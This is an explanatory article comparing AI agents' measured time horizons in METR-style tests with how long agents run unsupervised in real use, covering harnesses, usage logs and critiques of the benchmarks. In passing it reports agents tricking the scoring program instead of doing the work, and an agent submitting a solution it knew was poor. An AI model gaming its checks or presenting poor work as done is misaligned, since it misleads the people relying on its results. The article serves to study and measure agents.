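# How long AI agents can work in tests and how long they are left to work in use

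## Task length, run time and unsupervised time

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent repairing a program can open the files, change them, run the program, read the error and try again, and may continue for minutes or hours before anyone needs to look at it. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and other people now use them to search the web, answer customers or do research.

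Evidence on how long agents can work alone comes from tests and usage logs. Evaluators give agents test tasks and record how hard a task they can finish, measuring difficulty by the hours a skilled person would need. Companies that sell agents log how long the agents run before they stop or somebody steps in. In early 2026, one leading model scored nearly five hours in the tests, while only one run in a thousand in the logs of a popular coding agent lasted longer than about 42 minutes. People may be holding agents back, or the two numbers may simply measure different things.

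### One coding job from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a small job in its developer documentation. A person asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts (tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should). The model can only produce text, so it writes a request to run the tests. The software around it runs them and returns the result, which is three failures. The model then requests the contents of the file and its tests. After that it requests an edit and a second run, and all three tests pass. The model reports the fix in a sentence and requests no further tool, and the loop ends.

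The software around the model is called the harness, though evaluators often call it a scaffold. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as a layer that provides the tools and manages what text the model sees. A developer can also use the harness to cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent. A cap of two passes would have ended the job above before the edit. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools, which can take a long time for a request like "improve this codebase".

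A turn is one stretch of agent work between a person's message and the agent's next stop, so the whole repair job is one turn. Anthropic's developer documentation uses the word more narrowly, for a single pass through the loop, and by that count the job took four turns. The published figures on autonomy are based on the wider meaning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage logs, times each turn from when Claude begins working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

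### Four quantities under one name

Someone who says that an agent "can work for five hours" may mean any of four things.

The five hours may be human task time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the job. It measures the job's difficulty and doesn't depend on an agent attempting it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates it mostly by paying professionals to do its test tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might well be faster. METR uses results on these tasks to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the human task time at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

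Run time is the clock time the agent spends working. It depends on how fast the provider serves the model, how many steps the model takes and how long the programs it starts take to run. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but it does not publish exact run times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up.

Time without human input runs from one human contribution to the next, and it can be longer or shorter than run time. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five agent runs, each of which produced a draft research paper after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work. The logs record no research advice and no requests for permission. In one run, the agent also spent 6.3 hours idle because of usage limits, and nobody intervened during that time. In Claude Code, by contrast, a user can type a correction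 while the agent is working, and the model reads it within the same turn, so a long turn may include human steering.

Finally, permission is what the person or company deploying the agent allows it to do without asking, and for how long. This is an upper limit, and an agent may finish far below it.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a bug that would take a newcomer two hours to fix, then leaves for an hour. The agent finishes in 20 minutes. It can edit files and run tests freely but must ask before doing anything else. These numbers are invented, and each row after the first changes only one of the four quantities.

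| Case | Human task time | Run time | Time without human input | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job as described | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | Edit files, run tests |
| A bug in unfamiliar code that a person reads slowly and the model reads fast | 4 hours | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | Edit files, run tests |
| The same model, served 2.5 times faster | 2 hours | 8 minutes | 60 minutes | Edit files, run tests |
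| The developer cuts lunch short | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Edit files, run tests |
| The developer also allows new software packages, which this bug does not need | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | Edit files, run tests, install packages |

The speed-up in the third row is realistic, since Anthropic sells a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster. Anyone who measured autonomy by run time would see it fall from 20 minutes to 8, although the developer trusted the agent as much as before. The fourth row raises a different problem, which is that a log of turn lengths would be the same whether the developer stayed away for an hour, stayed away for half an hour, or watched the whole run without typing. So even a long stretch with no human input is weak evidence that nobody was supervising.

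### What belongs to the model and what belongs to the deployment

A time horizon describes a model together with the harness that evaluators put around it. METR tries a new model on a small development set, picks a suitable harness (sometimes Claude Code), and then runs the two together six times on each task in a larger set, without human help. A different harness might change the result, but customers' nervousness about leaving an agent unsupervised could not.

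Exercised autonomy, meaning how far a deployed agent actually works without human direction or approval, depends on the customer. Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" and says the model, its users and the product all shape it. The model may stop to ask questions when a request is unclear. Some users approve every step, while others let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. The product sets the defaults, which can change quickly. In February 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. By November, recent versions started by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. That change alone could lengthen the time between human inputs, even for a user who kept the same model and kind of work.

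*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design choice. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It then compares levels using the same model, tools and request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As operator, the user plans the work and opens the search engine, and the agent suggests queries. As collaborator, the user edits a plan drafted by the agent and keeps the data analysis for themselves, and the two work in parallel. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research over a longer stretch, returning to the user for preferences and feedback. By this definition, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent may have a good deal of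 autonomy if its task is simple and well scoped.

Products on the market vary in the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents that uses the same five levels, puts ordinary chat at the lowest level and the "deep research" mode of the same product at levels three to five. Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, gives the user no way to take part once a task has started. Its long unattended runs would reflect Perplexity's design as much as the underlying model's ability. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field's criteria and metrics. Benchmark scores don't measure how much involvement an agent requires from its user.

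### Five hours beside 42 minutes

Anthropic's study of 18 February 2026 compared the two kinds of measurement. METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, and that one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes.

The five-hour horizon is about seven times as long as the 42-minute turn. Anthropic warned that the two metrics "are not directly comparable", so the ratio does not show that people use only a seventh of the autonomy available to them. METR's tests have no human interaction and no real-world consequences, whereas in practice Claude pauses for feedback and users interrupt it. A more basic difference is that the five hours are human task time and the 42 minutes are run time. An agent that worked seven times as fast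 as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes. The turn figure also doesn't measure success, and presumably some of the long turns produced a working program and others did not. It covers all interactive use of Claude Code, where customers can choose among several models, and not just Opus 4.5.

The horizon estimate is also uncertain. In a January note for METR (2026) on the limits of the method, one of its main authors estimates Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The bottom of that range is under three times the 42-minute turn, and the top is 29 times. The first misreading the note corrects is that a horizon is "the length of time AIs can work independently", which is also the misreading that this comparison invites.

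Anthropic said that it did not try to reason from one metric to the other. It still concluded that together they suggest the latitude people give models "lags behind what they can handle", and it called this gap a deployment overhang. Other evidence in the study supports that conclusion, but the two metrics give it little support.

*SWE-chat*, by a Stanford team (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), later made a similar comparison. It collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, compared with a METR horizon that had by then reached 12 hours. As in the earlier comparison, nearly all turns were far shorter than the horizon, but the two figures measure different things, since a turn is timed by how long the agent runs and the horizon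 by how long tasks take people. Measured capability has kept rising. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described those capabilities as also getting harder to measure.

### Lagging, keeping pace or outrunning

Turn lengths alone do not show whether deployment lags behind capability, keeps pace with it or outruns it. In a 42-minute turn, an agent might slowly finish an easy job, do well at a job that would take a person five hours, or fail at one that would take a person 20 hours. To tell these cases apart, one needs to know how long the work people give to agents would take a person, and how it turned out.

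If deployment lags behind what agents can do, most of the work they are given should be well below the difficulty they handle reliably. Loosening supervision of the same model, for example by removing an approval step, would then have little effect on its success rate. The autonomy agents exercise in use could also rise between model releases, as users gain confidence.

If deployment keeps pace with what models can do, the longest jobs people delegate should be close to the length at which the success rate falls to the lowest they will tolerate. People would start delegating longer jobs soon after each stronger model came out. Giving an old model longer jobs would mostly produce more failures, at roughly the rate the tests predict.

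If agents were left to work for longer than they can manage, discarded work, later repairs and unauthorised actions would increase with the time between human inputs. Baumann and colleagues write that "autonomy is outpacing oversight", but this may be compatible with Anthropic's conclusion, because an agent can run for less time than it could manage and still ask for help too rarely. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their prompts.

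Any verdict also depends on what success rate counts as "can handle". The figure of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 is the task length at which the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed. A developer who can check the result in a minute may accept those odds, but someone whose agent moves money probably will not. In its note, METR says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, and that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. The same usage logs could therefore show deployment lagging behind the 50% horizon but running ahead of the 98% one. Horizons at such high success rates mostly cannot be measured yet. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, and the original study had about 170 tasks in all.

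## Controlled tests of how long a task agents can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used the range of lengths among METR's original 170 tasks to convert agents' pass rates into hours of human work, and METR has kept the same basic method since. One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a programmer about three seconds. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies to make it run 30 times faster.

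### From timed people to a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest time affects it more. When nobody succeeds, or METR hasn't asked anyone to try, a researcher or outside expert estimates the time.

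Each agent then attempts every task several times, with limits on its time and on how much text it can process. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score into a pass or a fail. On the machine-learning research tasks, which have no natural pass mark, the agent must match the average score people reached in about eight hours. METR's reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and they correct those scores.

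METR fits a curve to each agent's passes and failures. The predicted chance of success, p, is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human task time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount. A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success rate:

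horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has an h of 8 hours and a β of 0.8 (both invented). For the two-hour task above, t/h is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 0.8 is about 0.33, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.33, or 75%. For the 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 1/0.8 is about 0.18. Multiplying by 8 hours gives roughly 1 hour 25 minutes. This large drop from the 50% horizon is realistic, since the 80% horizons in the original study were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The formula would put this agent's 98% horizon at under four minutes, but METR has far too few tasks to test a prediction like that.

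When an agent has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, it mostly passes some tasks consistently and fails others consistently, rather than having an even chance on each attempt. For example, METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AI models. On 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, the repeated runs all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Rerunning a failed job is therefore often a waste of time, but a user who learns which jobs an agent can do may get much better than even odds on work of the same length.

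The task also has to be a single piece of work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

### Shorter doubling times and too few long tasks

In the first version of the test, published in March 2025, the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests to new software, which had only a small effect, but the larger set of tasks changed the estimates for the same models.

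| Model | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

On the new suite, the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. Over a year, doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 7, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but a good part of the apparent acceleration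 came from the choice of tasks.

Soon the new suite was also too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, since none is longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally and described the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already pass most of its tasks. To estimate the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails.

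Because there are so few failures, small choices in the analysis can change the estimates considerably. METR (2026) examined these choices in a research note later that month, after correcting a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, the highest of any model at the time. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on those tasks could explain the difference, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done so. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at the few machine-learning research tasks that account for most of the drop.

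When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to a little over two hours. The 50% horizon fell despite the better record because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. A few failures on very easy tasks make its slope gentler, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply.

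METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It had no horizons on this suite for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Larger numbers have circulated since, but they are converted from other measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) shows an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September 2026. The estimate comes from converting the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, into hours, rather than from testing agents on 27-hour tasks.

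METR tried to raise this ceiling in an update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

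### Whose hours they are

METR's task times come from people who are new to each project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters, using a small set of changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times predicted, but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

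If that ratio held more widely, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. The sample is small and comes from one organisation, so the conversion is rough. Even so, it makes it much less surprising that experienced developers give agents jobs they could do themselves in an hour.

The choice of reference person can also change the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source programs, using annotators' estimates of how long each repair takes. On these tasks the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the estimates for the easier repairs may be too short for an outsider, because the annotators had to imagine an engineer familiar with the code.

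In the original study, contractors made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. METR discards the failed attempts when estimating task lengths because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a failed attempt of six hours is still some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November 2026, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had already acknowledged that including them would make its task lengths longer.

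Errors in measuring task length can make time horizons look longer than they are. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts take within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Tasks listed as very long therefore include a disproportionate share whose lengths are overstated, because the person timed was slow or the expert guessed too high. Only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times. One correction that METR tried would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In a simpler check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

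The estimated growth rate is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the time people take to complete tasks. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of these human times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The confidence intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR explains that its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so doubling or halving all the times barely changes the slope.

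That defence is weaker if the error affects only the long tasks. The horizon doubled roughly seven times between GPT-4o, at about five minutes, and Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. If METR had overstated the length of long tasks by a factor of 2.3 and measured short ones correctly, a little more than one of those doublings would disappear. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned its stronger people to the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look too short, and growth would be faster than METR reports. METR itself notes that errors in the untimed long tasks may have distorted its picture of how fast growth accelerated in 2025.

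### When a longer task is not a harder one

METR's method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for an AI, and that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, checked this on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They allowed this relationship to curve and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results.

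The fitted line is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes three. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they used.

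Most of that gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range that includes GPT-4. Recent models have horizons beyond the flat stretch, so the correction barely changes the figures that people now compare with usage logs. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without reference to human hours, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's chart almost exactly. The chart therefore seems to track real differences in ability between models, whether or not human hours are a good unit for measuring them. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the regular relationship should continue for tasks longer than 30 hours, where another flat or steep stretch could appear.

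How long a task takes a person doesn't predict AI success on every set of tasks. METR's January note cites SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need, and the note's author says they don't know why there was no correlation.

Analyses disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too high or too low. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an essay that refits METR's data, estimates that they are about ten times too high. It argues that METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, while real tasks of that length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR's March note finds that most reasonable alternative curves would raise the 80% horizons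 of recent models, in some cases doubling them. METR fits only two numbers per model, so it cannot estimate the top of the curve separately from the middle, and the January note describes the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought". A person deciding how long to leave an agent alone probably cares more about the 80% horizon than the 50% horizon, but for now the 50% horizon is better supported.

### Clean tasks and messy work

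A program can score METR's older tasks because they have clear instructions, contain everything the agent needs and end in a result that is right or wrong. Much paid work is messier, with unclear goals, missing background or no automatic test of success. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether the problem is new. They found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Performance on both groups improved at a similar rate over time, and they found no sign of a plateau on the messier group.

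They also read the records of 63 failed runs to see what had gone wrong. An early version of GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that had already failed, as it did in 12 of its 31 failed runs. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32, and half of its failures came from abandoning the task too early. Agents still struggled when the task gave them no clear feedback or when they had to look for information they hadn't been given.

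METR scored even its messier tasks automatically, so this comparison leaves out much of what makes real work messy. For example, a maintainer may reject code that passes every test. In later experiments, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

Naam argues that horizons overstate what agents can do in real research, because tests that must be marked automatically favor clear-cut tasks. His strongest evidence is the far shorter horizons reported from inside OpenAI and Google. Those figures come from different tasks and a different scoring method, which may explain part of the gap, but METR itself also found that agents do worse on messier work.

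A related worry is that AI companies train on the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the first suite within the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI has openly targeted in training its coding models. Passing one or two more of the 14 would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The essay argues that progress on skills companies already concentrate on may not carry over to other work, though it does not accuse them of training to improve their place on the chart. The larger suites reduce the influence of any single task, but progress on them may still not carry over.

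In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the test's design more broadly, arguing that it is too weak for the influence the test has. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, which could support its result, although the horizons differ greatly from one field to another. In a reply published by Transformer, the AI news site that ran the essay, Witkin objects that those other benchmarks have the same faults, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. He says that annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and the companies train hard for all of the benchmarks.

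METR concedes much of this in its January note. Any task that a program can mark can also be used for training, so a test that didn't overstate the models' abilities would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. METR also accepts that its choice of tasks may favour or penalise AI in ways it has not noticed. It defends the narrower claim that the test measures how fast models are improving on software and research tasks, and says the exact horizon of any one model was never the main result. The objection about guessed times weakens that claim only slightly, because the doubling time changed little in ErnestScribbler's checks. The objections about realism and training are harder to answer, because reanalysing the same tasks cannot show how agents would do on different ones.

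In its November update, METR tested models on some work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models probably fall short on open-ended work because of how companies train them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. Someone choosing a research direction may wait months to learn whether the choice was good, and even then may not be sure. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

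Longer tasks are likely to make this problem worse. A contributor to the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most jobs taking a person more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained and suggests that the time horizon in its original form may eventually not be worth maintaining. Work that lasts months usually involves other people, who answer questions and change their minds about what they want. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if it got a manager's usual feedback, or could do the project with none. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks included such exchanges.

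## Experiments that change the software around the model

METR picks the harness for its tests, but customers use the same models inside products such as Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The published horizon is too low for a customer's agent if the product gets more out of the model than METR's software does, and too high if it gets less. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete. They also list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's main open measurement problems.

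### What a harness adds and takes away

A harness supplies the model's tools, and without the right one a model can fail a task it could otherwise have completed. *TxBench-PP* (2026), a benchmark of drug-research tasks, compared Claude Code and Codex with Pi, a small harness with three tools. Pi's pass rate was 4.4 percentage points above Claude Code's with the same Claude models, and 5.5 points above Codex's with the same GPT models. Codex never showed the model any figures, which lowered its score on tasks that depended on them. But more features don't always help, since Claude Code showed figures more often than Pi did and still scored lower.

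Long runs can also outgrow the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Claude Code summarizes the history when it gets too long so that the run can continue, though the summary may omit something the model needs later. mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness whose only tool is a command line, has no such feature, so its runs stop when the window is full. An agent can also save space by starting a subagent, which is another copy of the model, to search a large program. Only the subagent's answer takes up room in the main agent's context, but the main agent then depends on the subagent not having missed anything.

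Automatic retries can save a run from a brief network failure, or waste time on a step that will never work. A to-do list helps a model keep track of a job with many parts, but may also keep it following a bad plan. A stopping rule that ends hopeless runs also ends some that would have succeeded. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful run by the same model in the same harness. Some of the longest runs in usage logs may therefore come from agents that are stuck.

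### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

METR uses its small development set to choose a harness and adjust it to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The scored tasks are separate, so METR can't pick whichever harness happens to do best on them. After the scored runs, METR checks that the model had enough tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

METR mostly uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action.

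Critics suspected that both were worse than the commercial products. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the progress in late 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart missed it because METR tested every model in a harness called Inspect. Inspect is actually an open-source framework for running evaluations, and METR runs various harnesses within it. A reply on METR's behalf in the essay's discussion pointed out that METR had tested both products.

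In a comparison published on 13 February, METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, then compared the results with its existing ones for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To see how far chance could explain the differences, METR recalculated the horizons many times on randomly redrawn data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these recalculations, so there was little sign that either was better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

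To check whether the products needed more tokens than METR's harnesses, the researcher raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed. Some failures came from habits that suit a conversation better than a test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

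METR concluded that the choice of harness made no huge difference for these two models, but did not rule out a smaller one. The researcher thought that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might make the products moderately better. Earlier trials with other models, going back to April 2025, had found no major improvement either.

### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

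An agent's results vary between identical runs, so a single run in each harness can be misleading. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, another open-source harness, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. No harness was consistently best on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, nearly all of which annotators expected to take a person one to four hours. The table shows how many tasks three of the models passed in each run.

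| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 and 27 | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 11 | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 |

Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness altered the same share. With only 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time. On a larger set of easier tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. The harness did matter for some models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit.

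A few points in pass rate do not change a time horizon much. If a better harness raised the success rate of an agent with a β of 0.8, as in the worked example above, from 50% to 55% on tasks at the agent's current horizon, the horizon would grow by about 28%. To double the horizon, the harness would have to raise that success rate to about 64%. So for a strong model doing repairs of this length, a different harness probably wouldn't make the horizon METR measured several times longer.

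Harnesses probably mattered more for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected published results for GPT-4o that ranged from 23.2% in one harness to 38.8% in another. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that spread comes from combining two models.

There is less evidence on longer work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks, running each in Claude Code, OpenCode and the harness made by the model's own developer. The best of three attempts scored about the same in every harness, but the average varied more, because some harnesses gave more consistent results. The average probably matters more to someone who leaves an agent alone for an afternoon, because they get only one attempt.

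The choice of harness affects how much work an agent does much more than how well it performs. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness around the same model changed the pass rate by up to 8 points and the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, likewise found that the harness affected quality modestly and run time substantially. Two products could therefore have very different turn lengths in usage logs while completing much the same jobs.

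### A company run for 500 simulated days

Commercial harnesses did worse than a minimal one on a much longer task that wasn't mainly programming. In that task, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. The effects of a decision may take weeks to appear, and the score is the cash left at the end.

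The team built a minimal harness because OpenCode and Pi had not managed context reliably enough in early runs. The harness has a command line and tools for reading and editing files. At the start of each simulated week, it clears the history and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit.

They then ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Both models did worse than in the minimal harness and took far fewer turns (passes through the loop) per simulated day. The team suspects the products' built-in instructions, which are written for software engineering, were responsible. That seems plausible, since a programming job is often finished once the tests pass, while running a company requires attention every week.

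Luck may explain some of the difference in money, since GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run in the minimal harness with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The team had also designed the minimal harness around the simulation's weekly cycle, an advantage that Claude Code and Codex lacked. The drop in activity is better evidence of a harness effect, because it appeared with both models. Even in the minimal harness, no model matched a simple fixed-rule program, which ended with $15.8 million.

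### Tests the agent can run and cases it cannot see

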